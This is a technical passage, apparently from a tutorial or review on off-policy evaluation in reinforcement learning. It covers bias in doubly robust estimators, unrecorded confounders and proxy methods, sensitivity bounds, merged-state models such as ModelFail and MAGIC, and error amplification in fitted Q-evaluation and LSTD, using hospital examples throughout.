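*Model Misspecification and Bias for Inverse Probability Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators* (Waernbaum and Pazzagli, 2017) derives when adding a wrong reward model to wrong probabilities reduces the bias. For the policy of treating everyone, let δ = π_b/π̂_b − 1. Importance sampling has a bias of E[δr], and the doubly robust estimator has a bias of E[δ(r − r̂)], so the reward model subtracts E[δr̂]. This reduces the size of the bias if E[δr̂] has the same sign as E[δr] and is less than twice as large. In one of the paper's examples, where the true mean was 10.11, adding the reward model shrank the bias from −0.11 to −0.01.

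A reward model can therefore be quite inaccurate and still improve on importance sampling. It must be more accurate to improve on self-normalized importance sampling when the errors in the weights have little relation to the outcome, because that estimator then has little bias. In simulations with good overlap, where both models omitted squared terms, the doubly robust estimator had the smallest total bias in two of three designs, and self-normalized importance sampling had the smallest in the third.

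Their comparison leaves out the direct method, but the same reasoning applies. The correction reduces the direct method's bias if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size needed. In Kang and Schafer's original simulation, the direct method's estimate needed a correction of +0.84, but the corrections they tried tended to lower it. An evaluator who does not know the true value cannot check this condition directly, so it is worth working on the probability model and looking for variables the reward model lacks.

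### What the clinicians saw but nobody recorded

Better modeling cannot help if the missing variable was never recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor, 2020) studies sequences of decisions in which the logging policy responds to a hidden state, while the target policy can use only the recorded history. The correct importance weight divides by the probability of the action given the hidden state, which the analyst cannot estimate. The natural substitute, the probability given the recorded history, can produce an arbitrarily large error.

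They show this with an example that has six hidden states and only two possible observations. With the reward parameter α set to 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give a true value of about 0.59 for the logging policy and 0.12 for the target policy. Importance sampling with the substitute weights estimates the target policy's value as 0.62, so it ranks the much worse policy higher.

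Their solution uses proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. The idea is easiest to see with a single decision. Suppose that nobody recorded severity in the hospital example, but the records show who came by ambulance (40% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones). They also contain a blood test taken before treatment, whose result arrived after the clinicians had decided. It was abnormal for 20% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones. The treated patients then look like this:

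| Treated patients | Number | Abnormal test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came by ambulance | 400 | 65% | 54% |
| Came another way | 100 | 40% | 74% |

Between the two rows, abnormal tests rise by 25 percentage points and recovery falls by 20. Each additional point of abnormal tests therefore goes with 0.8 points less recovery, which gives the line

recovery rate with treatment = 1.06 − 0.8 × (share with abnormal tests).

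Among all 1,000 patients, 45% had abnormal tests, so the estimated value of treating everyone is 1.06 − 0.36 = 0.70, which is correct. Using the ambulance and the test as ordinary inputs to both models would raise the estimate only from 0.58 to about 0.62, because these inputs are imperfect substitutes for severity.

In general, the analyst looks for a function h(w,a) of the outcome-side proxy w (here the test) whose average matches the average reward at every value of the treatment-side proxy z (here the ambulance):

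E_b[ h(w,a) | z, a ] = E_b[ r | z, a ].

The value of always taking action a is then the average of h(w,a) over all patients. *ProximalFM* (2026) explains that z (the ambulance) may be directly related to the choice of treatment, and w (the test) may directly affect the outcome. However, among patients with the same severity and treatment, the ambulance must be unrelated to recovery. The test must be unrelated to both the treatment and the ambulance among patients with the same severity. If ambulance patients recover more often because they arrive sooner, the estimate will be wrong, and the hospital cannot test for this without data on severity.

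### Proxies over several decisions

For sequences, Tennenholtz and colleagues use the previous and current observations as the two views of the hidden state. Their method requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. For each action, the matrix of probabilities of the current observation given the previous one must also be invertible. With two possible observations, this means the previous observation must change the probability of the current one. The condition fails if the hidden state is drawn independently at each step, because the previous observation then doesn't help predict the current one.

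Inverting large matrices estimated from data can produce large errors. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore also propose a model that splits the state into a recorded part and a hidden part, and includes separate observations of the hidden part. The matrices then need only as many rows as there are hidden values.

They tested this version in a simulated clinic. The doctor's choices and the patient's rewards depended partly on the doctor's mood and on how healthy the patient looked to the doctor, neither of which was recorded. The proxies represented information that software might extract from the doctor's notes. A parameter between 0 and 1 set how strongly the hidden variables mattered. In a typical environment, the bias of importance sampling grew with this parameter, while the proxy estimate stayed accurate. Above 0.3, importance sampling wrongly ranked the target policy above the logging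 policy.

Tennenholtz and colleagues also searched for environments in which their method had no clear advantage. In one, the matrices were nearly impossible to invert when the hidden variables had a strong influence, so the proxy estimate became noisy. In another, importance sampling remained unbiased despite the hidden variables. Each environment had ten million simulated patients, only four decisions per patient and two binary hidden variables. A hospital would have far fewer records and no guarantee that its proxies meet the conditions.

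In *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders*, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2020) assume nearly the opposite, that the hidden variables are independent from one step to the next. Their example is an app that advises people with diabetes when to inject insulin. Unrecorded meals and exercise affect both the injections and blood glucose. The method uses the recorded states and actions as proxies for these hidden events. It also needs a model of how the events relate to the records, which the analyst must obtain separately. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether the hidden variable persists, as severity does, or changes quickly, as meals do.

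Three papers from 2025 extend proxies to more settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* uses extra proxies for the reward, which lets the logging policy depend on both recorded and hidden states. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding* uses past and current observations much as Tennenholtz and colleagues do. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* uses proxies to recover the reward part of an environment model.

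Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, notes that the usual proxy methods require the analyst to assign each proxy a role and then solve an unstable equation, which is especially hard with many proxies. Modeling the hidden variable instead leaves bias if the model is wrong. Jung's method learns a short summary of all the recorded variables that makes the treatment groups comparable, without assigning roles. The proxies must still carry enough information about the hidden variable, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* cautions that the ones available in practice often may not.

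### Bounds when there are no good proxies

Without suitable proxies, an evaluator can ask how far the estimate could move if a hidden variable had a limited influence on treatment. The marginal sensitivity model, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) credits to Tan, limits the odds of treatment. If π_b(a|x) is the probability given the recorded variables and π_b(a|x,u) the probability given the hidden variable as well, it assumes that

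1/Γ ≤ [ π_b(a|x,u) / (1 − π_b(a|x,u)) ] / [ π_b(a|x) / (1 − π_b(a|x)) ] ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means no hidden influence. In the hospital example, the estimated probability is 0.5, so the odds are 1. The true odds are 0.25 for mild cases and 4 for severe ones, so the true Γ is 4.

With Γ = 4, a treated patient's weight could be anything from 1.25 to 5. The 500 treated patients must still represent all 1,000, so their weights have to add up to 1,000. The highest possible value comes from giving the large weights to patients who recovered. If 100 of them have a weight of 5 and the other 190 a weight of 1.25, the value is (500 + 237.5)/1,000, or about 0.738. Giving the large weights to patients who did not recover produces the lowest value. The same calculation for other values of Γ gives:

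| Γ | Treat everyone (true value 0.70) | Treat no one (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.680 |
| 1.5 | 0.483 to 0.650 | 0.600 to 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.435 to 0.685 | 0.520 to 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.363 to 0.738 | 0.425 to 0.800 |

The two ranges begin to overlap at a Γ of about 1.3, so a fairly weak hidden influence could overturn the hospital's conclusion that treating no one is better. The hospital could not tell from the bounds which policy is better. In the row for Γ = 2, both ranges exclude the truth, which shows the danger of choosing too small a value.

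Γ cannot be estimated from the records. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, policymakers choose it based on how much they believe the records leave out. If another credible method gives bounds, they can use those as a reference, as the paper does with the random assignment of eligibility in a job-training study. An evaluator can also omit a recorded variable and see how much the estimated odds change. If omitting kidney function changes them by a factor of 2, a Γ of 1.2 would be hard to defend for everything the clinicians saw but did not write down.

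*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises trusting the estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. This advice is sensible only if Γ is realistically large, since any range is narrow when Γ is close to 1. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) covers several ways of limiting hidden influence within one framework and uses pretrained networks to compute the bounds. That makes it easier to try many values of Γ, but choosing one still takes judgment.

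Bounds become much less useful when there are several decisions, because a hidden variable can distort the weight at each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes applications to sepsis treatment and to a trial with autistic children. The bounds could still establish which policy was better with Γ above 5 when the hidden variable affected only one decision, but they became uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5 when it could affect every decision.

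## Check what merged states do over several decisions

A reward model's own errors also add up over a sequence. Suppose the model is off by at most ε for every state and action the target policy would reach, and its predictions of the next state are exact. Each of the H decisions then adds an error of at most ε, so the estimated value is off by at most Hε. With discounting, the error at step t is multiplied by γ^t, so the total is at most ε/(1 − γ) however long the sequence is. If ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.2 for ten undiscounted decisions and 2 for an endless sequence with γ = 0.99.

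This kind of growth is fairly harmless, because the total reward usually grows with H as well. The average error per decision is still at most ε, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

Errors in predicting the next state do more damage, because they carry forward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that at each step the model assigns up to a share δ of the probability to the wrong next states. After t steps, its predicted mix of states can be wrong by up to tδ. The limit on the total error is then

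Hε + δ × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = Hε + δH(H − 1)/2.

With ε and δ both at 0.01, this is 0.55 for ten decisions. For 100 decisions it is 50.5, about half of the largest possible value.

A model that omits part of the state merges cases that lead to different later states, so δ may not be small. Merging can also hide which action earned a reward that arrives several steps later.

### A model that gives every policy the same value

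In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) built a small example of this problem, called ModelFail. Each episode has two decisions. The first action leads to an upper or a lower state and has a reward of 0. The second action has no effect, but the reward that follows it is 1 in the upper state and −1 in the lower one. The model treats the starting, upper and lower states as one state. A medical equivalent would be a treatment whose result appears a day later, in records that show neither the day nor the patient's condition.

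The logging policy chooses the action that leads to the upper state 88% of the time, so its true value is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The target policy chooses that action 12% of the time, so its true value is −0.76.

Thomas and Brunskill fitted a table of average rewards and transition rates to the records and computed the target policy's value from it, a form of the direct method. The three states look the same, so the table treats them as one. Half of the recorded decisions lead back to that state and half end the episode, whichever action was taken. Both actions also have the same average reward, which is zero at the first step and 0.76 at the second, or 0.38 overall, so the choice of action makes no difference in this model.

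Thomas and Brunskill also told the model that episodes last two steps. It predicts 0.38 for the first step and a 0.5 chance of earning another 0.38 at the second, so its estimate for any policy is

0.38 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.57.

For the target policy this is 1.33 too high. The mean squared error should therefore level off at about 1.33², or 1.8, however many records there are. In the experiment, the model's error did level off above zero, while the errors of the importance-sampling methods kept falling. (The paper gives 0.38 as the model's prediction for every policy, and 0.5 and −0.5 as the true results of the best and worst policies. These are averages per step. The true totals over two steps are 1 and −1.)

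More detail in the state does not always help. The table shows what the model would estimate with unlimited data under different designs:

| What the model has | Logging policy (true value 0.76) | Target policy (true value −0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| One merged state, stopped after two steps | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One merged state, with the end of the episode learned from data | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Time step | 0.76 | 0.76 |
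| Time step and previous action | 0.76 | −0.76 |

Adding the time step makes the estimate exact for the logging policy but worse for the target policy. Adding the previous action solves the problem because it shows whether the episode is in the upper or lower state.

Importance sampling gives the right answer without any of these additions. Both policies choose actions using only recorded information, so the recorded action probabilities are correct. The method would fail if unrecorded variables had influenced the logging policy. Episodes that went to the lower state make up 12% of the records and get a weight of about 7.4 for the first action, while the others get about 0.14. The weighted average is −0.88 + 0.12 = −0.76.

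Thomas and Brunskill's best importance-sampling method was a weighted doubly robust estimator, which self-normalizes the weights at each step. Its mean squared error was orders of magnitude below the model's, even though it used the same faulty model for its predictions. According to the summary at the end of the paper's appendix, the model did better by a factor of ten in ModelFail, but in the detailed results this happened in a different test, ModelWin.

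### Why the estimate is right for the logging policy

In the table's second row, the merged model is exactly right for the policy that produced the data. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that this holds in general for models fitted to incomplete observations. This is why, in their two-state example, the fitted rewards of +10 and −10 were each right for the policy that produced the data.

The reason is a matter of counting. Let N(o) be the average number of times an episode visits observation o. The fitted transition rates are the shares of those visits that led to each next observation, so

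N(o') = (share of episodes that start at o') + Σ_o N(o) P̂(o'|o).

The real episodes and the fitted model both satisfy these equations, so the model predicts the right number of visits, N(o). The fitted reward R̂(o) is the average reward per visit, so summing N(o) × R̂(o) gives the right total reward. In ModelFail, each episode visits the merged state twice and earns an average of 0.38 per visit, for a total of 0.76.

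The model can match the average return in the records and still be wrong about everything else. It does not capture when in an episode the reward comes or what causes it, so the match is no evidence about the target policy, as in the hospital example.

### Reweighting the model toward the target policy

If a merged model is right for the policy that produced its data, an analyst can try to build the model that the target policy's data would have produced. Chaudhari and colleagues do this by counting each recorded step ρ_t times, where ρ_t = w_0 × w_1 × … × w_t is the product of the importance weights so far. The transition rates become

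P̂(o'|o,a) = Σ ρ_t 1[o,a,o'] / Σ ρ_t 1[o,a],

where the sums run over all steps of all records, and 1[…] is 1 when a step matches the description and 0 otherwise. They weight the average rewards in the same way.

In ModelFail, the weighted records still average two visits per episode, but the weighted reward is now zero at the first step and −0.76 at the second. The average is therefore −0.38 per visit, and the total is −0.76, which is the target policy's true value. The model still has only one state and still doesn't represent the effect of the first action.

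As the data grows, this estimate converges to the target policy's true value, even if the observations leave out important parts of the state. The guarantee requires overlap, correct action probabilities, and policies that act only on the observations. It holds for only one target policy, so the analyst has to build a new model for each one.

Using ρ_t increases variance, because it is the same product of weights that makes importance sampling unstable over long sequences. Chaudhari and colleagues reduce the variance by multiplying only the c most recent weights. They call this clipping, although it limits the number of weights, not their size. In a test problem where the next observation depended on the last k steps, a c below k left an error in the model, while a larger c left almost none. ModelFail needs c = 2, because with c = 1 the reward at the second step gets a weight only for the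 second action, which has no effect, and the estimate goes back to 0.76.

The experiments compared the reweighted model with an ordinary one on four simulated problems with hidden state: a small graph, a pole-balancing task and two simplified Atari games. In most of these problems, the ordinary model had a bias that more data did not remove. The reweighted model's error fell as the data grew, and using only recent weights often reduced it further, including in a game that lasted about 100 steps on average.

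### Merging states on purpose

The same argument suggests that merging states need not be a problem. In *Abstract Reward Processes*, Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (2024) deliberately merge states into a small number of clusters, then use the weighted records to estimate how often the target policy would move from one cluster to another and what it would earn in each. The model has no actions because it describes only what happens under the target policy. If the analyst uses the full product of weights, the estimate converges to the true value for any choice of clusters.

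The method is a self-normalized form of importance sampling when it uses a single cluster and the full product of weights. If it merges no states and uses only the latest weight, it is close to an ordinary model of rewards and transitions. The settings in between trade bias against variance.

Dropping old weights also does less harm in the clustered model than in importance sampling. Importance sampling with only the last three weights assumes that earlier actions had no effect on today's reward. In the clustered model, earlier actions can still affect today's reward by changing which cluster the patient is in. Dropping old weights adds no lasting bias if the last c clusters contain everything useful for predicting the next one.

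The paper tested its method on a pole-balancing task, a simulator of sepsis treatment based on intensive-care records, and an Atari-style game, each with several amounts of data. A standard algorithm with random starting points produced the clusters. The best settings were 32 clusters for the pole-balancing task, 16 for the sepsis simulator's 747 states and 8 for the game's 400 states. With these settings, the method had a lower error than every competitor in all twelve comparisons. In the sepsis simulator, its error was about a tenth of the best competitor's.

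However, the researchers could identify the best setting only because they knew the true values. The median setting is a fairer guide to what an analyst might get, and it beat the competitors in seven of the twelve comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the clusters or the number of weights. The method also needs the logging policy's action probabilities.

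Sorting patients into a few dozen coarse states, as the diuretic study did, is therefore not enough reason to reject an estimate. It matters more whether the analysts reweighted the data toward the target policy, and how many of the weights they used.

### Using the model only where it works

Importance sampling works well on ModelFail, but it can be much worse than a model when the model is correct. In Thomas and Brunskill's ModelWin, which shows this, the model uses the true state. Each episode has 20 steps, and the choice of action matters at ten of them. At those steps, one action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the other action reverses these probabilities. The logging policy picks the worse action 73% of the time, and the target policy picks it 27% of the time.

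Even a perfect model can't predict whether a particular reward will be 1 or −1. The doubly robust estimator multiplies the resulting prediction errors by the importance weights, which can reach about 22,000 by the tenth choice. At that point, nearly 1,600 records give as much information as one record from the target policy. The model had a mean squared error about ten times lower than any other method, including the weighted doubly robust estimator.

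Thomas and Brunskill's answer is an estimator called MAGIC, short for "model and guided importance sampling combining". It first computes a series of estimates that switch from importance sampling to the model at different steps. Apart from doubly robust terms that reduce the variance, the estimate that switches after step j is

g_j = Σ_i Σ_(t≤j) γ^t ŵ_(i,t) r_(i,t) + γ^(j+1) Σ_i ŵ_(i,j) V̂(s_(i,j+1)),

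where ŵ_(i,t) is record i's product of weights through step t, divided by the sum of those products over all records. The first part covers the rewards through step j. The second uses the model to predict the rest from the state that each record had reached. Setting j = −1 gives the model's estimate alone, and setting j to the last step gives the weighted doubly robust estimate.

MAGIC then averages these estimates, with shares x_j that add up to 1. It chooses the shares to minimize the estimated squared error,

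xᵀ ( Ω + b bᵀ ) x,

where Ω contains the variances and covariances of the estimates, and b contains their biases. The records give a reasonable estimate of Ω, but b is difficult because it depends on the unknown true value. MAGIC computes a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. If g_j lies inside the interval, its estimated bias is zero. Otherwise, its estimated bias is its distance from the interval.

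This choice favors the model when data are scarce. Suppose the model's estimate has a bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while the weighted doubly robust estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3. A 90% interval around the doubly robust estimate is about ±0.5, so it will usually contain the model's estimate. MAGIC then treats the model as unbiased and gives it more than 99% of the weight if the two errors are independent. With 100 times as many records, the interval shrinks to about ±0.05, the estimated bias rises to about 0.25, and the model's weight drops to around 1%.

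MAGIC therefore protects against a misspecified model only when there is enough data to reveal the bias. Thomas and Brunskill also note that if the average importance weight in the sample is close to zero (it should be about 1), the importance-sampling estimates are less reliable than Ω suggests. Evaluators who use MAGIC should report how much of the estimate comes from the model and how much from importance sampling, because an estimate that is 99% model has all of the model's problems.

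### A hidden state that clears up

In ModelFail and ModelWin, MAGIC roughly matched whichever method was better. It did better than both in a third test, Hybrid, where an episode begins with ModelFail and continues with ModelWin. Thomas and Brunskill compare Hybrid to a robot that can't determine its position at first but later can, or tutoring software that hasn't yet determined what a student understands.

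It is best to switch from importance sampling to the model after the first two steps. Importance sampling then handles the part the model cannot represent, with weights of at most about 55, and the model handles the remaining 20 steps, where it is accurate. Using importance sampling throughout would allow weights of up to 1.2 million, and using the model throughout would keep the error from ModelFail.

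MAGIC's mean squared error was 100 to 1,000 times lower than that of earlier methods, including the doubly robust estimator. It was also about ten times lower than that of a simpler version that could only average the model's estimate with the weighted doubly robust one. Averaging a biased estimate with a noisy one was less accurate than using each method for the right steps.

Switching helps MAGIC here because the hidden state appears early. If it appeared only near the end of a long episode, importance sampling would have to cover everything up to that point, and MAGIC would gain little from switching. Switching would therefore help more in a hospital where patients are hardest to assess on admission than in one where unrecorded complications develop after a week.

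### An episode one step too long

A model can also have the wrong time limit. Thomas and Brunskill tested this in a 4 × 4 grid with deterministic moves and rewards, where episodes stop after 100 steps. They gave one version of the model the correct limit and another a limit of 101.

The mistake affects predictions near the end of an episode, where the second model includes rewards from after the episode has stopped. A missing or incorrect time index causes the same kind of error. The value of being in a given square depends on how many steps remain, so without the correct time the model combines situations with different values.

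An error of one step in 100 in the model's time limit had a large effect. When both policies were nearly deterministic and episodes were long, the weighted doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error at least ten times lower than that of any other method tested, including the model with the wrong limit. With the correct limit, the model did very well, and the doubly robust estimates were identical to the model's when all of them used the full data. As the data grow, random error shrinks, but the error from the wrong limit remains.

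When the logging policy moved at random and episodes tended to be shorter, the doubly robust methods were only slightly better than the model with the wrong limit, and only with enough data. This makes sense because how the model handles the last step has less effect on an episode that ends early. An evaluator can check their own data by counting how many records reach the cutoff, such as the end of an eight-day follow-up. If many do, the model needs the time remaining as an input.

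### How much history to use

Adding history to the state can replace missing information, as the previous action did in ModelFail. The whole history is the safest choice in principle, but with two actions and two observations, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps, so almost every patient's history would be unique. In *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2023) point out that the errors of methods that use the whole history grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when the target policy looks only at the current observation. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden.)

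A shorter history is enough if the system gradually forgets its past. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a health app that sends prompts to encourage exercise. A person's mood affects the response and lasts for a while, but the app doesn't measure it. They estimate the long-run average reward by weighting each reward only for the current action and the k actions before it:

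V̂ = average over people i and times t > k of ( w_(i,t) × w_(i,t−1) × … × w_(i,t−k) ) r_(i,t).

If the last k + 1 actions are those the target policy would have chosen, the person's mood should be close to what it would be if the target policy had chosen every action. How close depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. If that influence is multiplied by e^(−1/2) at each step, at most 5% of it remains with k = 6. If no single weight exceeds 2, the product of the seven weights is at most 128. A larger k would reduce the bias, but each added step would double the largest possible product.

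Unlike MAGIC, which uses importance sampling for the first steps of an episode, this method uses it for the most recent steps and needs no model. Hu and Wager prove that the error shrinks as a power of the number of observations, and more slowly when the policies differ more or the effects of the past take longer to fade. Evaluation with hidden state is therefore harder than when the full state is visible, but easier than when nothing is known about how the past affects the future. Their result assumes that the logging policy did not respond to the hidden state, as in trials where the app chooses prompts at random.

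In some problems, the full state becomes visible from time to time. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, restart the weights at those moments. Their method estimates how often the target policy would be in each visible state at each step, and builds each estimate from the previous one, so the weights have to cover only the decisions between two visible states.

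One test of the new method used a longer version of ModelFail that returns to a recognizable starting state every second step. The logging policy chose between two actions at random, and the target policy chose them 20% and 80% of the time. Over 50 steps, the full product of weights has an average square of about 4.7 million, compared with 1.85 over two steps. Ordinary importance sampling was competitive in short episodes, but its error grew quickly with episode length, and the new method was more accurate in long ones. The new method also matched the direct method on ModelWin. In a hospital, a complete set of tests every morning might serve as the recognizable state, if the results capture everything that matters for later outcomes.

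### History in the action probabilities

The model of the logging policy can also use history. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) studies how importance sampling can become more accurate when analysts estimate the action probabilities from past states and actions, even if they know the true probabilities and those depend only on the current state.

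Estimated probabilities, like self-normalized weights, correct for chance imbalances in who was treated. Zhou and colleagues show that for a single decision with few possible states, importance sampling with estimated probabilities is exactly a doubly robust estimator whose reward model is a table of average rewards.

Using a longer history lowers the variance of importance sampling in large samples but increases its bias in small ones. It also lowers the variance of the doubly robust estimator if the model of later rewards is misspecified, but makes no difference if that model is correct. It raises the variance of methods that weight by how often each policy visits a state, such as Xie and colleagues' method.

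These results assume that the recorded state is complete, so they are about precision and do not show that history can compensate for an incomplete state.

### Letting later observations stand in for the hidden state

Later observations can also reveal a hidden state. A patient whose condition was worse on Monday than the records showed will often have worse test results on Tuesday. Uehara and colleagues use these later observations to avoid using the whole history or the long products of weights.

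Their method looks for a function g of the current and next few observations (and the actions between them), F, whose average in each hidden state S equals the target policy's value from that state:

E_b[ g(F) | S ] = V(S).

This works like filling in missing questionnaires from the next day's tests, but it estimates the value instead of the missing reward. If patients are in one of two hidden conditions, worth 10 and 4, and the next test is normal for 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, g must average 10 in the first group and 4 in the second. It is therefore 12.4 after a normal test and 0.4 after an abnormal one. Averaging g over patients at the start then gives the target policy's value, even though no one knows each patient's condition.

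An analyst doesn't know the values 10 and 4, so the method finds g from an equation that uses only recorded data:

E_b[ w ( r + γ g(F') ) − g(F) | history ] = 0,

where w is the weight of the current action alone and F' is the same set of observations one step later. The equation says that the value now should equal the reward plus the discounted value at the next step. It has to hold on average for every recent history. Patients with different histories have different mixes of hidden conditions, so a function that satisfied the equation for only one condition would fail for some of those histories.

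The future observations and the recent history must therefore both carry enough information about the hidden state. When everything is discrete, the possible futures and the possible histories must each be at least as numerous as the hidden states. Looking several steps ahead makes the condition on futures easier to satisfy. The logging policy may respond to the current observation but not to the hidden state, so this setting differs from that of proxy methods for unrecorded influences on treatment. Under these and some technical conditions, the error does not grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

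The method would fail in ModelFail. The upper and lower states have different values but look the same and lead to the same later observations, so any function of those observations has the same average in both. The previous action, however, identifies the state perfectly. Before choosing between the two approaches, an evaluator should check whether what came before, what comes after, or neither gives information about the missing part of the state.

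## Choose a value-estimation method the features can support

When patients receive a series of decisions, the direct method relies on Q̂(s,a), the estimated long-run value of an action under the target policy. Hospital records don't contain this value, because clinicians kept following the old policy after the first dose. Analysts usually estimate it one step at a time, by fitting the current state's value to the reward plus the model's own estimate of the next state's value. If the features cannot represent the true values, the error affects both the model and the targets it is fitted to, so it can grow much larger than in an ordinary regression.

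### Fitted Q-evaluation and LSTD

Fitted Q-evaluation repeats a regression many times. It starts from f_0 = 0. In round k, the analyst computes a target for each logged step,

y_i = r_i + γ Σ_a' π_e(a'|s'_i) f_(k−1)(s'_i,a'),

and fits f_k(s,a) to these targets by least squares. The first round predicts the next reward, the second predicts the next two, and so on. If the model has a separate entry for every state and action, and the data cover them all, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the true values.

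Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) applies to linear models, θᵀφ(s,a), where φ is the list of features. It solves directly for the point at which the rounds would stop changing. At that point, the errors average to zero when multiplied by each feature:

E_b[ φ(s,a) ( r + γ θᵀφ(s',π_e) − θᵀφ(s,a) ) ] = 0.

Here φ(s',π_e) is the average of the next state's features over the target policy's actions. Rearranging gives Aθ = b, with

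A = E_b[ φ(s,a) ( φ(s,a) − γ φ(s',π_e) )ᵀ ] and b = E_b[ φ(s,a) r ].

Neither method needs the logging policy's action probabilities, which makes both attractive for hospital data.

### A line through two states

Suppose there are two states and no choice of action. State A has a reward of 1 and always leads to B. State B has a reward of 0 and always leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1 for A and 0 for B. The model has a single feature, which is 1 in A and 2 in B, so it must predict θ for A and 2θ for B and cannot represent the true values.

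If 30% of the logged steps start in A, the best linear fit minimizes 0.3(θ − 1)² + 0.7(2θ)², which gives θ = 0.3/3.1, or about 0.097. For LSTD,

A = 0.3 × 1 × (1 − 1.8) + 0.7 × 2 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.04 and b = 0.3,

so θ = 7.5. LSTD predicts 7.5 for A and 15 for B. Its root mean squared error over the logged states is about 13.0, compared with 0.52 for the best fit, or 25 times as large.

Fitted Q-evaluation reaches the same answer slowly. Its first round gives 0.097, which is the best possible coefficient, because the rewards in this example equal the true values. But with that coefficient the model predicts 0.19 for B, and the next round adds this error to the targets. The coefficient rises to 0.91 after ten rounds and 5.5 after a hundred.

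The result depends heavily on how often each state appears in the data:

| Steps starting in A | Best coefficient | LSTD coefficient | LSTD's error relative to the best | What fitted Q-evaluation does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.36 | 2.3 times | Settles at 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.059 | 1.25 | 5.2 times | Settles at 1.25 |
| 30% | 0.097 | 7.5 | 25 times | Settles at 7.5 |
| One third | 0.111 | None | | Grows by 0.111 every round |
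| 50% | 0.200 | −2.5 | 6.8 times | Exceeds 5,000 after 100 rounds |

At a share of one third, the equation becomes 0 × θ = 1/3, which has no solution. As the share rises past that point, the LSTD coefficient jumps from huge and positive to huge and negative. All these figures assume unlimited data.

Some bad results are easy to spot. A predicted value of 15 is impossible because the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. But with 20% of the data from A, the predictions are 1.25 and 2.5, which look reasonable even though they are far from the true values.

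### How much the error can grow

In their 2023 paper on misspecified value functions, Amortila and colleagues study the ratio used in the table, which they call the approximation factor:

α = ‖v̂ − v‖ / min_f ‖f − v‖.

Here v is the true value function, v̂ is the estimate, and f ranges over the functions the model can represent. The double bars stand for root mean squared error over the logged states. A factor of 1 means the method finds the best function available to it.

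Plain least-squares regression, the special case γ = 0, has a factor of 1 with unlimited data. Its targets are rewards, which do not depend on the model. The factor applies only to the logged states, so the fit can still be poor where a new policy acts, as in the dose example.

For LSTD, Amortila and colleagues derive the excess error exactly. Let e(s) be the true value minus the best fit. Then

θ_best − θ_LSTD = γ A⁻¹ E_b[ φ(s) e(s') ].

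The best fit's errors average to zero when weighted by the current state's features, but LSTD also depends on the errors at the next state, which may not average to zero under the same weighting. In the example, every step leads to B, where e = −0.194. The average feature is 1.7, so the weighted average of the next-state error is −0.329. Multiplying by the discount factor, 0.9, and dividing by LSTD's denominator, 0.04, gives −7.40, which is the best-fit weight (0.097) minus the LSTD weight (7.5).

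In this example, the best fit's errors always have the same pattern over the two states, so the formula gives a factor of 25 for any rewards whose true values do not lie on the line. A very small misspecification would grow by the same factor as a large one.

In general, two quantities limit the factor:

α ≤ √( 1 + ( γ κ / σ )² ).

κ measures how large an error can be at the next states, as represented by the features, relative to its size over the logged states. It is large when logged steps often lead to states that are rare in the data. In the example, κ is 1.15, but it would be about 10 if only 1% of the steps started in B.

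The other quantity, σ, measures how close A is to being impossible to invert. With one feature, σ is the size of A divided by the average squared feature, here 0.04/3.1 = 0.013. The bound is then about 80, well above the actual factor of 25. If the logged states have the target policy's long-run frequencies, the factor is at most 1/√(1 − γ²), or 2.3 for γ = 0.9.

### When a better method could help

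The factor of 25 is LSTD's own. An analyst who can tell A from B could record that A leads to B, compute the true values of 1 and 0, and fit the line to those, which would give 0.097. Amortila and colleagues work out when such an improvement is possible by finding the best factor that any method could guarantee with unlimited data. They also consider a stricter measure, the largest error in any state:

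| States in the data | Can the analyst tell all states apart? | Best factor, average error over logged states | Best factor, largest error in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes or no | Grows with κ/σ, like LSTD's | About 1 + (1 + γ)/σ_min(A) |
| All present | No | Grows with κ/σ, like LSTD's | 2/(1 − γ) |
| All present | Yes | 1 | 1 |

σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A and equals 0.04 in the example. The entries that depend on κ, σ or σ_min(A) are accurate up to a constant and describe the worst case, so a particular problem may be much easier.

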